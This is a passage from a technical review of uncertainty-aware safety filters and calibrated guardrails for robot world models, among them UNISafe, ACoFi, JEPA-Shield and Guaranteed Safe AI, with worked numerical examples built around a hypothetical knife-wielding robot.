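Networks that start from different random weights and learn the same dynamics tend to agree where training data was plentiful and to differ where it was scarce. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, use this in a filter called UNISafe, which treats a transition as unsafe if the predictions for it differ too much. Beside a finished world model, they train five or ten small networks, each of which predicts the next latent state from the present one and an action. Each network outputs a mean and a spread, and the disagreement is

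   u = H(all predictions pooled) − average of H(each prediction)

Here H is the entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. Subtracting the second term removes the randomness that all the networks predict. Suppose two networks predict the distance between the knife robot's blade and a person. If both predict 1.3 metres, give or take 0.3, then u is zero, even though the person's movement is uncertain. If one predicts 0.6 metres and the other 1.6, each give or take 0.1, then u is about 0.69.

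UNISafe scores transitions because predicted states can look normal even when they are wrong. In one example, the training data never showed a simulated car entering a certain danger zone. For actions that would take the car into the zone, the world model predicted that it would jump to a safe place. The safety value had a balanced accuracy of 77 percent when Seo and colleagues scored only how unusual the predicted latent state was, and 94 percent when they used disagreement.

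The filter combines disagreement with the ordinary safety margin l(z):

   margin = min { l(z), κ (ε − u) }

The threshold ε is the most disagreement the filter allows, and κ is a positive scaling factor. The safety value uses this combined margin, so the backup policy learns to steer away from unfamiliar regions before reaching them. If the backup action's disagreement also exceeds ε, the robot halts and waits for a person.

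Conformal calibration sets the threshold ε from held-out runs. For a simulated task with blocks, Seo and colleagues took the 95th percentile of disagreement within each of 100 runs and set ε so that, in at least 95 percent of new runs of the same kind, at least 95 percent of transitions have disagreement below ε. As with DreamGuard, this limits false alarms but not missed dangers, because the calibration runs contain no examples of the unknown failures.

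In the block task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The table gives outcomes over 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Safety value without disagreement | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe without the correction for expected randomness | 54% | 18% | 28% |

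The last version failed least often but ran out of time in more than a quarter of the runs. Seo and colleagues used a real robot arm to replay 50 recorded Jenga runs in which the tower had collapsed. The tower collapsed in 8 percent of the replays with UNISafe and in 82 percent with the ordinary filter.

Disagreement helped most when the training data contained no failures. In a simulation of a car avoiding an obstacle, a filter trained only on safe runs did no better than guessing, while UNISafe reached a balanced accuracy of 84 percent. After the researchers added 500 runs of random driving, some of which ended in failure, both filters reached 97 percent.

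Seo and colleagues acknowledge that a prediction may be wrong even when the transition is familiar. They also note that their small networks are separate from the world model and may not share its errors.

### Rollouts that drift back to familiar states

Disagreement can also fall while a rollout is getting worse. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied the recurrent world model used in the Dreamer family of agents, on which UNISafe also builds. They trained it with five random seeds on each of four simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged figure run, and added an ensemble of five predictors. For each seed and task, they ran ten 50-step rollouts from each of the ten starting states with the lowest disagreement and each of the ten with the highest.

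To measure the true error, a decoder was trained to estimate the simulated body's positions from the latent state, and its estimates were compared with the positions the simulator produced for the same actions. From familiar starting states, the error grew along the rollout while disagreement stayed low. From unfamiliar ones, disagreement started high but quickly fell to the level of the familiar states, while the error kept growing.

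Berger and colleagues suggest that the learned dynamics pull rollouts towards regions of the latent space that the training data covers well. A simplified version of the knife robot shows how this could hide an error. Suppose a person stays 0.5 metres from the blade, but people in most of the training data are 1.5 metres away. At each step, the model wrongly moves its predicted distance halfway towards 1.5 metres. Two other predictors move it 45 and 55 percent of the way, so they disagree less as the predicted distance approaches 1.5 metres.

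| Step | Real distance | Predicted distance | Error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 m | 1.00 m | 0.50 m | 0.10 m |
| 2 | 0.5 m | 1.25 m | 0.75 m | 0.05 m |
| 3 | 0.5 m | 1.38 m | 0.88 m | 0.03 m |
| 4 | 0.5 m | 1.44 m | 0.94 m | 0.01 m |

The guardrail cost is zero at every step, when it should be 0.5. A monitor that checks only the later steps would rate them as very reliable. A monitor that stores the disagreement from step 1 would do better if the start of the rollout is unfamiliar enough to push that disagreement over the threshold.

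Across 5,000 rollouts per task, the model systematically predicted higher rewards than the simulator gave for the same actions. Its reward predictions were accurate when it could update its latent state from new observations. Berger and colleagues suggest that the familiar regions the model drifts towards tend to be those where the trained agent performs well. By the same reasoning, a guardrail cost would be too low if the training data mostly showed careful behaviour.

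The evidence for the error growth is fairly strong, since errors grew with both versions of the latent state that Berger and colleagues tested. The evidence for the cause is weaker because it comes from two-dimensional plots of the latent space, which they treat as observations rather than definitive findings. They also did not test a JEPA, and they suspect the cause lies in the particular way these recurrent models learn their latent states.

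A driving simulation shows a similar loss for an actual hazard. Kwon, Delavari and Nam, in *The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap*, trained a probe to detect an obstacle from the latent state. Its AUROC was 0.85 on states updated from observations but fell to 0.71 over 15 steps of prediction, so the rollout was gradually losing information about the obstacle. The ensemble's disagreement detected the obstacle with an AUROC of 0.52, barely better than guessing. The planner avoided no obstacles until it received their coordinates from the simulator. These results come from a single training run.

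Hansen and Wang's warning signals, including the variation between random seeds, correlated well with the quality of 24-frame rollouts. The two results are compatible because a signal can rank whole rollouts reasonably well and still decrease as the error grows within a single rollout.

### Checking the safety value against its target

Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, look for errors in the safety value instead of the latent state. Their method, ACoFi, uses a network Q(z, a) that estimates the safety value of taking action a in latent state z. After the action, the encoder computes the next latent state from a real observation, and the system can compute the target that Q should have matched:

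   R = (1 − γ) l(z(t)) + γ min { l(z(t)), V(z(t+1)) }

Because γ is slightly below 1, R is approximately the smaller of the present margin and the next state's safety value. The score is max(0, Q − R), which counts only overestimates of safety. Suppose the margin before a movement of the knife was 0.5, Q rated the movement at 0.3, and the next camera image gives a state with a safety value of 0.1. Then R is about 0.1 and the score is about 0.2.

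ACoFi keeps a record of these scores and raises the safety value it requires when overestimates become frequent. It sets the requirement with adaptive conformal inference, a version of conformal calibration that doesn't need exchangeability. The method takes a high quantile of past scores as its error band and adjusts the quantile after every step:

   α(t+1) = α(t) + η (α − miss(t))

Here α is the accepted miss rate, α(t) is the rate currently used to choose the quantile, η is a step size, and miss(t) is 1 if the last score exceeded the band and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers α(t), which widens the band. With α = 0.2 and η = 0.05, as in one of the paper's experiments, the share of misses over T steps differs from 0.2 by at most 17/T. However the world behaves, the share is therefore at most 37 percent after 100 steps and 21.7 percent after 1,000.

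The guarantee applies to the learned safety value. In the long run, the next state's value falls below the predicted limit in at most a fraction α of steps, which bounds collisions only if the learned value tracks real danger. The experiments also measure safety by the learned value. In a simulated car task with 1,000 steps per run, a filter with a fixed threshold spent an average of 140 steps in states whose learned value was below the limit. ACoFi with α = 0.1 spent 20 steps there and reached fewer goals (0.80 per run, compared with 1.16). Huriot and colleagues report no collision counts for these runs, and they assume that errors in the value correlate with real changes in safety.

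### Measuring the prediction error directly

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, argue that both signals can stay low when the world model is wrong, because neither directly compares a prediction with what happened. Their filter does so at every step:

1. The encoder computes the latent state z(t) from the new observation.
2. The filter computes the error e(t) = ‖z(t) − ẑ(t)‖, where ẑ(t) is the state the model had predicted, and adds it to a buffer.
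3. Adaptive conformal inference chooses a radius q from the errors in the buffer. A calibrated maximum, q_max, limits this radius.
4. The predictor computes the next latent state for the proposed action.
5. A gradient search finds the lowest safety value V among all latent states within the radius of that prediction.
6. If this lowest value is at or below a small threshold, the backup policy takes over.

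When the predictions have been accurate, the radius is small and the filter behaves almost like an ordinary one. Poor predictions increase the radius, so the filter checks a wider range of states and intervenes earlier. At the start, when the buffer holds little data, the filter uses the full radius q_max.

The coverage theorem combines the adaptive radius with the calibrated maximum. With probability at least 1 − α_cal, the share of steps on which the error exceeds the radius is at most

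   α + α_traj + (max(α, 1 − α) + η) / (Tη)

where α_traj is the share of steps in a calibration run that may exceed q_max, and α_cal is the share of runs that may break even this rule. In the hardware experiment, α was 0.2, α_traj and α_cal were both 0.25, and η was 0.05. The theorem therefore gives a limit of 45 percent of steps plus 17/T, with a probability of at least 75 percent. For the first 30 steps, or two seconds at 15 steps per second, this limit exceeds 100 percent and rules out nothing.

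The theorem also assumes that new runs are exchangeable with the calibration runs. Cao and Bansal point out that the filter can break this assumption if the calibration runs contain none of its recovery movements. They say the method is reactive and has no formal safety guarantee. The radius covers errors in the latent state, but V may still be wrong about every state inside it.

### A slippery patch, a vase and a tomato

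The clearest comparison of the three signals comes from a test in which a simulated car entered a slippery patch at step 10 and moved 1.5 times as fast there as in any of the 1,500 training runs. The predictors in UNISafe's ensemble had all learned the normal speed, so they made the same wrong prediction, and their disagreement stayed below its threshold until the car hit an obstacle. ACoFi's score stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the patch. Its value function had learned from rollouts at the normal speed, so its estimates stayed consistent with each other while the car approached the obstacle too fast. The latent prediction error rose sharply on the patch, and Cao and Bansal's filter steered the car away in time.

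This is one illustrative case, and the developers of the method that succeeded chose it. In their own tests, Huriot and colleagues varied a similar car's speed at random, and ACoFi roughly halved the number of steps with a learned safety value below the limit. In those tests the speed varied around the trained value, whereas on the slippery patch it was always higher. UNISafe's limitations are consistent with what Seo and colleagues had said about familiar transitions.

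In a second simulation, an arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. Cao and Bansal ran the task with only the world model's natural errors, and then with two added faults, changing the time covered by each prediction or giving the model observations that were two or four steps old. With only the natural errors, their filter had the fewest failures and a success rate similar to the others. With the added faults, it had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than ACoFi or an ordinary latent filter.

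UNISafe had the lowest failure rate under the added faults, but it often stalled. It repeatedly classified the arm's situation as unfamiliar, returned control to the backup policy and left the task unfinished. Stalling is much better than breaking a vase, but a stalled robot would have failed with the pan of wax on a hotplate, where waiting was dangerous.

In the hardware experiment, a real arm threw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. For each of three conditions, Cao and Bansal replayed 20 originally successful throws and 20 failed ones with each of four filters, for a total of 480 runs.

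| Condition | Ordinary filter | ACoFi | UNISafe | Cao and Bansal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar throws | Many failures prevented | Many | Many | Many |
| Sudden forceful throw | Few | Few | Many | Many |
| Observations ten steps old | At most half as many as Cao and Bansal | At most half | At most half | Many |

UNISafe handled the forceful throws because the movement was unfamiliar. When the observations were old, each image looked normal, and disagreement stayed below the threshold in the run that Cao and Bansal show in detail. UNISafe did not stall in these tests, probably because the arm was replaying recorded movements instead of responding to the new situation.

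Cao and Bansal's search takes 40 milliseconds per step on a fast graphics card, compared with 17 or 18 for the other filters. That fits within the 67 milliseconds available at 15 steps per second. It would be harder to fit the search into the time available on a faster robot, or in a planner that has to check thousands of candidates.

### What prediction error cannot detect

The predicted and observed latent states come from the same world model. In Cao and Bansal's version, the encoder also receives the predicted state as an input, so a wrong prediction could pull the observed state towards it. A large difference between the two states is still good evidence that something is wrong, but a small one only shows that the model's prediction is consistent with its own encoding of the observation.

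None of the three signals can detect a hazard that never affects the latent state. Each depends only on latent states and actions, so the impossibility result of Mootz and colleagues applies to all of them. One of their trained encoders failed this way in a test run. The cart reached the end of its track, where the true safety margin is zero, but the safety function on the latent state still gave 0.26.

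In the maze, Mootz and colleagues also measured how little information about the block the world model had kept. For two scenes that differed only in the block's position, the median distance between the latent states was about 1/100,000 of the distance between unrelated hazardous scenes. Prediction error would probably rise, but only after the ball had hit the block and stopped short of its predicted position.

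Many hidden hazards leave some trace, but a weak trace is useful only if the measurements are very precise. If a hidden variable x affects the retained one with strength c, a monitor can estimate x by dividing the retained variable's unexplained movement by c. With c = 0.01, an error of 0.005 in measuring that movement becomes an error of 0.5 in x.

Rotating the latent space also leaves the prediction error unchanged, even though a fixed guardrail cost then measures something else. Merging categories is slightly easier to detect, because the model may predict movements a little less accurately. But the merged "moving obstacle" appears in both latent states, so the robot has no sign that the guardrail can no longer distinguish a person from other moving obstacles.

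Even when an error is visible, the filter can detect it only after the robot has acted, and it may need several errors before it reacts. Suppose the knife robot's buffer holds 100 errors of at most 0.02 metres, α(t) is 0.2, and a person begins to move so that every new prediction is wrong by 0.3 metres. The first miss lowers α(t) to 0.16, but the corresponding quantile is still one of the small errors. The radius reaches 0.3 metres only after four misses. At 15 steps per second, this takes just over a quarter of a second, during which a blade moving at 2.4 metres per second travels 0.64 metres.

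With only ten old errors in the buffer, the first miss would have been enough to make the filter react. A short buffer or a larger step size makes the filter react faster, but also makes it intervene more often after harmless errors. The car reached the slippery patch early in the run, when its buffer was still short, and the danger built up over several steps. A person who suddenly reaches across the counter gives the filter much less time, and it can't undo a cut.

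### Faults and signals compared

The table assumes that the fault occurs alone and that engineers retrain the monitors along with the world model. "Measured" entries come from experiments, "proved" entries follow mathematically from the stated assumptions, and "inferred" entries follow from how the signal works.

| Fault | Disagreement | Value consistency | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar movement | Usually detects it (measured) | Mostly misses it (measured) | Usually detects it (measured) |
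| Familiar scene, changed dynamics | Misses it (measured) | Misses it (measured) | Detects it (measured) |
| Long rollout drifts to familiar states | Misses it (measured) | Unclear | Detects it only as the robot acts (inferred) |
| Hazard wholly absent from the latent state | Misses it (proved) | Misses it (proved) | Misses it (proved, and measured on a simulated cart) |
| Correct prediction, wrong cost function | Misses it (inferred) | Misses it (inferred) | Misses it (inferred) |
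| Planner selects an underestimated cost | Detects it if the plan is unfamiliar (inferred) | May detect it after the first action (inferred) | May detect it after the first action (inferred) |
| Latent space rotates, cost stays fixed | Misses it (inferred) | Misses it (inferred) | Misses it (proved) |
| Categories merge | Misses it (inferred) | Misses it (inferred) | Detects it weakly at best (inferred) |

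The measured entries are less general than they look. The entries for unfamiliar movements are based on how often each filter prevented a bad throw, which depends on the filter's threshold and backup policy as well as its warning signal. The entries for changed dynamics come mainly from the slippery car and the delayed observations. Nobody seems to have tested any of the three signals on a guardrail cost whose latent space was still changing.

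Combining the signals would help with the first two faults. Disagreement can flag an unfamiliar action before it is taken, and prediction error can show that familiar dynamics have changed. The round-trip check adds some protection against plans that exploit the model. None of these signals helps when the hazard is missing from the predicted states or the cost function is wrong, because they can then all correctly show no problem with the model's own numbers.

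### Fresh labelled outcomes

Comparing the guardrail's decisions with what happened is the only check that covers every fault in the table. A person, or an instrument that doesn't rely on the world model, records whether an accepted action caused harm. The burning oil, the hand behind the cupboard door and the person the model now treats as a trolley would all appear in this record as injuries with a low guardrail cost.

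The outcomes have to be fresh because both the model and the planner change. Labels collected with an earlier encoder don't show whether the cost still works after an update, and labels from random movements may not cover those the planner selects. Mootz and colleagues list the second problem as future work because their calibration data came from random pushes.

Testing on fresh outcomes takes a long time when harm is rare. To show with 95 percent confidence that a robot causes harm in fewer than one in 10,000 movements, engineers need about 30,000 independent movements without harm. At 20 movements a day, that takes more than four years. Engineers would have to restart the count after any important update to the model.

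Measuring how many dangers the guardrail misses is harder still, because it requires dangerous cases. To set a conformal threshold that accepts at most a share δ of hazards, engineers need at least 1/δ − 1 labelled hazards, which is 49 when δ is 2 percent. If one movement in 10,000 is hazardous, they would have to record about 490,000 movements to find 49. In the simulated maze, by contrast, 17 percent of random pushes were hazardous, and Mootz and colleagues could use 598 hazards for calibration.

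When a working guardrail blocks an action, the robot doesn't carry it out, so nobody learns whether blocking it was necessary. The labels can also be incomplete. In the maze, Mootz and colleagues trained their encoders on labels that omitted contact during the pushes themselves, then corrected the labels before the evaluation.

Engineers can obtain labelled outcomes more easily by using substitutes, such as a padded dummy, a blunt blade or a record of near misses. Each substitute again raises the question of whether the encoder represents it like the real thing, since a dummy may have a different latent state from a child. *ICAT* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead builds test cases for video world models from real incident reports and safety manuals. It finds that the models often understate or omit signs of danger and severe consequences. Such tests can expose a bad predictor before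 anyone gets hurt, but they cover incidents that have already happened and been recorded.

Engineers can't let a catastrophic harm happen even once to get a labelled example. They can collect outcomes only for earlier warning signs, such as a rising temperature or a shrinking distance, and they need to measure these independently of the encoder.

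## Tying the guardrail to measured quantities and error bounds

Engineers can measure distance and temperature without the encoder, so they can check how many metres or degrees a world model's predictions are off by and leave a margin for errors of that size. Several recent robot systems do this. The world model still predicts latent states, but the safety limit applies to a physical quantity computed from them.

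### How JEPA-Shield works

Kim, Yuceel and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-Shield*, built a system that parks simulated vehicles using images from an overhead camera. The vehicle must not hit anything, leave the parking area or jackknife, which means that the trailer folds up against the tractor. The system has five parts:

1. The world model is LeWM, the small JEPA from the planning experiments. After training it on recorded driving, the researchers freeze it.
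2. A motion decoder turns the predicted latent states into positions and headings relative to where the vehicle is now. It learned to do this from the measured positions in the recordings.
3. A second decoder marks the unsafe areas in the current camera image. Its training penalises a missed obstacle more than a false alarm.
4. An error tube surrounds the predicted path. Conformal calibration sets its width.
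5. The backup manoeuvre is to brake to a stop. The shield lengthens a plan one step at a time and checks whether that much of the plan, followed by braking, stays within the limits everywhere in the tube. At the first failure it stops and keeps the last version that passed.

The planner samples hundreds of action sequences, applies the shield to each, and averages the results, giving more weight to those with a low task cost. It applies the shield again to the average, because safe routes to the left and right of a pillar can average to a route into the pillar. The vehicle carries out the first 0.2 seconds of the plan, takes a new image and plans again.

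### The tube in numbers

Suppose the knife robot predicts its distance from a person over three steps. Later predictions are usually less accurate, so engineers first choose a typical error for each step, here 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10 metres. In one calibration run, the predictions are off by 0.01, 0.06 and 0.08 metres. Dividing each error by the typical error for its step gives 0.5, 1.2 and 0.8. The run's score is the largest value, 1.2.

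Nine runs have the scores 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2. For an accepted miss rate of one in ten, the conformal rule sets q to the ninth score, 1.2. The tube extends q times the typical error to either side of the prediction.

| Step | Predicted distance | Allowance for error | Lowest distance in the tube | At least 1 m? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 m | 0.024 m | 1.776 m | Yes |
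| 2 | 1.40 m | 0.060 m | 1.340 m | Yes |
| 3 | 1.10 m | 0.120 m | 0.980 m | No |

The predicted distances alone would pass, but the third step fails when the tube is included, so the robot keeps only the first two steps and then brakes. If it predicts that braking would stop the blade at 1.25 metres, the lowest distance in the tube is 1.13 metres, which is acceptable.

Each run has a single score for its worst step, so the one-in-ten limit applies to the whole path, not to each step separately. Kim, Yuceel and colleagues used 1,000 recorded runs and a miss rate of 5 percent, which makes q the 951st-lowest score.

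The tube also covers angle errors, which matter a great deal for a trailer. If the predicted heading of a ten-metre trailer is off by five degrees, its rear end is almost 0.9 metres from its predicted position, even on a nearly straight path.

### Results on three parking tasks

The researchers ran 96 trials on each of three tasks. The third used a photorealistic reconstruction of a real car park. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the vehicle parked without any violation.

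| Version | Car | Tractor-trailer | Photorealistic car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full JEPA-Shield | 84.4% | 82.3% | 99.0% |
| Shield without the error tube | 78.1% | 72.9% | 97.9% |
| No shield | 75.0% | 60.4% | 84.4% |
| Penalty on a learned clearance estimate | 29.2% | 35.4% | 57.3% |

The full system had no violations in 288 trials. Its only failures were trials in which the vehicle didn't park. Without the shield, 34.4 percent of the tractor-trailer trials were unsafe. Removing only the tube caused some violations on the first two tasks.

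The design in the last row is the closest to LeCun's guardrail cost. A network estimates the clearance from obstacles directly from the predicted latent states, and the planner adds a large penalty when the estimate is negative. On the three tasks, 36.5, 41.7 and 12.5 percent of trials were unsafe. The design used the same kind of planner and the same task cost terms, so the way it computed safety probably accounts for much of the difference.

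If the trials are independent and typical, zero violations in 288 trials gives 95 percent confidence that the true violation rate is below about 1 percent. For the tractor-trailer alone, the upper bound is about 3 percent. All these trials took place in simulation.

### What the guarantee covers

Kim, Yuceel and colleagues prove that a plan satisfies the physical constraints with a probability of at least 95 percent, under conditions that are much narrower than the tests:

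- The vehicle carries out one plan to the end without replanning. In the tests it replanned every 0.2 seconds, so a manoeuvre of 25.4 seconds involved about 127 plans. Adding up a 5 percent risk for each gives more than 100 percent, so the theorem sets no useful limit for the whole manoeuvre.
- The constraints hold at the ends of the 0.2-second blocks. At its top speed of 1.5 metres per second, the vehicle travels 0.3 metres between two checks.
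- Obstacles stand still. In a kitchen the guardrail would need a second tube, for the movements of the person.
- The map of unsafe areas misses nothing. Calibration covers errors in the predicted motion only, so if the encoder drops an obstacle that is visible in the image, the tube does not make up for it.
- A valid backup manoeuvre exists at the start.
- The plan is exchangeable with the calibration runs.

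The last condition is hard to meet when a planner picks the best of many plans. Each calibration run used one recorded action sequence from an expert or a controller. The tractor-trailer planner evaluates 3,840 sequences each time it plans. If the tube failed to contain the real path for 5 percent of them, or about 190, some of those would score well because the model wrongly predicts that they clear a corner.

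A search for the lowest cost tends to pick such sequences. The paper acknowledges that its guarantee does not hold for all candidates at once, and that the selected plan must itself satisfy exchangeability.

Engineers could calibrate q on plans that the planner selected, but changing q changes which plans pass the shield, and so which plans the planner selects. Engineers would have to fix q first and then measure on fresh runs how often the selected plan leaves its tube.

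### Carrying error sets through the planner

JEPA-Shield measures the error of a finished prediction, whereas *Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) calibrates the error of a single step and computes how it spreads through the plan. Its planner chooses the actions together with a feedback rule for correcting the robot's course when a new observation differs from the prediction. These corrections slow the tube's growth. A good feedback rule has the kind of effect shown in the earlier table of error growth, where lowering the growth factor from 1.2 to 0.8 reduced the ten-step bound from 0.52 to 0.09 metres.

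Allowing each step a miss rate of δ/T limits the total risk over a plan of T steps to δ. For example, a total risk of 10 percent over ten steps means 1 percent per step, which requires at least 99 calibration transitions. By the theorem, every real latent state then lies inside the tube with probability at least 1 − δ, assuming that the errors the robot meets while following its plans are exchangeable with the calibration errors. The planner also has to keep the tube inside the region of latent space where most of the calibration data lies.

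The safety limit is less firmly tied to measurement than in JEPA-Shield. A classifier trained on labelled images predicts whether a latent state violates the constraint, and a separate conformal threshold makes this check stricter. The theorem does not cover the classifier, so a complete bound on harm would also have to include its errors.

The table gives the percentage of trials without a violation, from about 35 trials per task.

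| Method | Joint-angle limit | Cube kept below 9 cm | Rope kept off an obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated tubes | 100% | 94.3% | 100% |
| Same planner without tubes | 100% | 30.6% | 69.4% |
| Latent safety filter | 100% | 0% | 37.1% |

The tubes made a large difference on two of the three tasks and added little to the planning time. These tests were also run in simulation, and the only version of the planner that Nath and colleagues tested on real robot arms had no safety constraints.

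### A margin proportional to the model's error

Both systems rely on statistics from recorded runs. Lutkus and colleagues instead derive a margin from the largest error the latent model can make. They start from a certificate, a function φ of the latent state that is positive in the safe region. A controller chooses actions for which, according to the model, φ never falls faster than at the rate αφ:

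   dφ/dt ≥ −αφ

As φ approaches zero, the permitted rate of decrease approaches zero too, so φ never becomes negative in the model. The real latent state moves differently from the prediction, by at most γ per second. If φ changes by at most L per unit of change in the latent state, then in the real system

   dφ/dt ≥ −αφ − Lγ

The right-hand side reaches zero at φ = −Lγ/α, so φ cannot fall below that value. The certificate therefore holds for the real system only to within a margin of Lγ/α, and halving the model's error halves the margin.

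For the knife robot, let φ be the distance minus 1 metre, so that L = 1. With an error of 0.1 metres per second and α = 2 per second, the margin is 0.05 metres, so the controller must aim for 1.05 metres to guarantee 1 metre. A larger α reduces the margin, but it lets the blade approach the limit faster and so requires stronger brakes.

In the paper's example, two simulated cars have to stay 4.5 units apart while a disturbance pushes them together at up to 1 unit per second. With α = 2 the margin is 0.5, so the controller aims for a separation of 5, and the cars never came closer than 4.5. The latent state was easy to trust because the researchers wrote the encoder by hand to output the cars' relative position and one heading. They leave control from camera images to future work. For a cart and pole with a learned encoder, they estimated the constants on a grid of test points, and they say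 this is not a rigorous verification.

The margin covers only what the encoder keeps. Mootz and colleagues add the fiber defect D, the amount by which true safety can vary among situations with the same latent state, so the true safety margin can be as low as

   −(Lγ/α + D)

In the earlier example of a robot that doesn't represent people's arms, D was 0.7 metres. To guarantee one metre from the hand, the robot has to stay 1.75 metres from the body, which is the sum of that metre, D and the 0.05 metres for model error. Engineers then have to verify again that the controller can hold this stricter limit.

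### Training latent states on measurements

A readout in metres works better if the latent state contains the measured quantity in an accessible form. Two recent methods train a JEPA to produce such latent states. *Is Forward Prediction Enough?* (Yan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces one of them, PSG-JEPA, which trains a small network to estimate the robot's joint angles, gripper state and hand position from each latent state. A second network estimates the change in joint angles from a pair of latent states. The errors of both networks also train the encoder.

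Readouts of the gripper's rotation had a correlation with the true value of at most 0.11 after ordinary JEPA training and as high as 0.98 with PSG-JEPA. When planners were given the same short training on moving a cube, PSG-JEPA raised the success rate from 80.7 to 95.0 percent. It also raised average success on three tasks with a real two-armed robot from 60.0 to 79.3 percent.

*Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds a similar task, state alignment, to a JEPA that already learned to reconstruct its actions. The measurements cover the full physical state of each simulation.

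| Task | Actions only | Actions and measured state |
|---|---|---|
| Two rooms | 94% | 100% |
| Reaching | 63% | 85% |
| Pushing a block | 83% | 98% |
| Moving a cube | 85% | 87% |

Neither paper tested the method as a safety measure. PSG-JEPA's measurements all concern the robot's own body, so training on them adds no pressure on the encoder to represent a person's hand. That would require measured positions of people in the training data. The added networks train together with the encoder and can adapt as it drifts, so this training does not keep the coordinates fixed for a frozen guardrail. Yan and colleagues discard the networks after training, but a guardrail could keep one as its readout.

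### Why an update voids the calibration

The proof for JEPA-Shield requires the world model and decoders to be fixed before calibration. After an update, the calibration errors come from the old model and the next error from the new one, so the errors are no longer exchangeable.

Suppose the knife robot's model improves on average, but its worst errors grow, and the correct q rises from 1.2 to 2.1. At the third step, the allowance should be 0.21 metres instead of 0.12. A plan with a predicted distance of 1.15 metres still passes with the old tube, because the lowest distance in that tube is 1.03 metres. With the correct tube, the lowest distance would be 0.94 metres and the plan would fail.

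Stating the limit in metres makes the repair easier because the distances measured in the recorded runs are still valid. Engineers can refit the decoders, run the stored images and actions through the new model, and compute new scores. They need to keep these runs out of the update's training data, or the errors will look too small. If the planner chooses different movements with the new model, they also need new runs. A robot that learns continuously would never have a valid calibration, which is one reason JEPA-Shield freezes its world model.

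### Harms without an agreed measure

The measured quantity doesn't have to be physical. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) builds safety filters for language-model agents and defines failure by outcomes rather than by the agent's words. For a shopping assistant, the safety margin could be the user's bank balance minus their monthly cost of living. Anyone with access to the account can check this margin, and the filter can learn which purchases lead to financial trouble later.

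Pain, humiliation, deception and loss of privacy have no such measure. Engineers can choose a proxy, such as a facial expression for pain, and calibrate the error in predicting it. This calibration measures how well the model predicts the expression, but not how often the person is in pain without showing it. Even for the bank balance, someone has to decide whether an expensive operation that empties the account counts as harm.

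### Checking a specification against a world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes a broader proposal that every high-risk AI system should have a quantitative safety guarantee. This requires a world model that describes what the system's actions will do, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it will not. JEPA-Shield is a small example of the same structure, with limits on position and angle as the specification.

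The paper ranks world models from level 0, no world model, to level 5, where the guarantee holds in every possible world. A trained simulator that people cannot inspect, such as a JEPA, is at level 1. A causal model that human experts have audited is at level 3. The paper also ranks specifications from level 0 to level 7. Hand-written rules for a few properties are at level 3, and logical rules that use neural networks to recognise concepts such as "person" are at level 4. Level 7 would contain everything that people might want in every context.

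One objection is that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model can include a measure of its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that satisfies the specification in the model does so in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n over n steps. With an error probability of one in a thousand, this bound is about 90 percent after 100 steps but only 37 percent after 1,000. The same authors also argue that any other approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world too, and that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate models are possible. This last argument is weaker than it looks, because an AI could have an accurate model that nobody can audit.

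Because people's behaviour is especially hard to predict, the paper suggests modelling a set of possible behaviours and proving that the system is safe under all of them. If a person can move at up to 1.5 metres per second and the arm needs half a second to stop, the knife robot can add 0.75 metres to the distance it keeps from them without predicting what they will do. This works well for collisions but would work badly for a system that gives advice, because hardly any advice is provably safe if the model allows people to do anything with it.

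The specification is the harder problem. Dalrymple and colleagues call harm a vague predicate, with borderline cases on which people disagree, and suggest using several specifications or a probability distribution over them. They write that society would ideally decide which risks are acceptable through collective deliberation. The proof cannot show that the specification is right. For example, a verifier could prove that the robot's knife always stays at least a metre away from people, even if the robot pours burning oil over one of them. If a neural network defines "harm", the people who label its training examples largely determine what counts as harm in the proof.

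When the paper appeared, Dalrymple was already leading a funding programme for this approach at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Other work uses many world models instead of one.

### The most cautious plausible theory

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, ask how to bound the probability of harm when nobody knows which world model is correct. They assume that one of the candidate models, which they call theories, is correct. Averaging the models' estimates can understate the risk if incorrect models with low estimates outweigh the correct one. The highest estimate cannot be lower than the correct model's, so a guardrail that uses it never underestimates the risk.

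Suppose the knife robot considers three theories about a person at the counter.

| Theory | Probability given the data | Chance of harm if the robot acts |
|---|---|---|
| The person stands still | 0.70 | 0.1% |
| The person turns round | 0.25 | 2% |
| The person steps forward | 0.05 | 60% |

The average chance of harm is about 3.6 percent, so a guardrail with a 5 percent limit would allow the movement. Under the most cautious theory, the chance is 60 percent, so a guardrail that used that estimate would block the movement.

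With enough theories, one of them will predict disaster for almost any action, so the method has to exclude implausible ones. It ranks the theories by probability and keeps a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. With α = 0.1, the third theory falls below the required probability of 0.1 and is excluded, which leaves a bound of 2 percent. With α = 0.03, it stays, and the bound is 60 percent.

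Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability, the true theory stays in the set at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. If the three theories have equal priors and δ is 0.1, α must be below 0.033, so the guardrail must consider the third theory.
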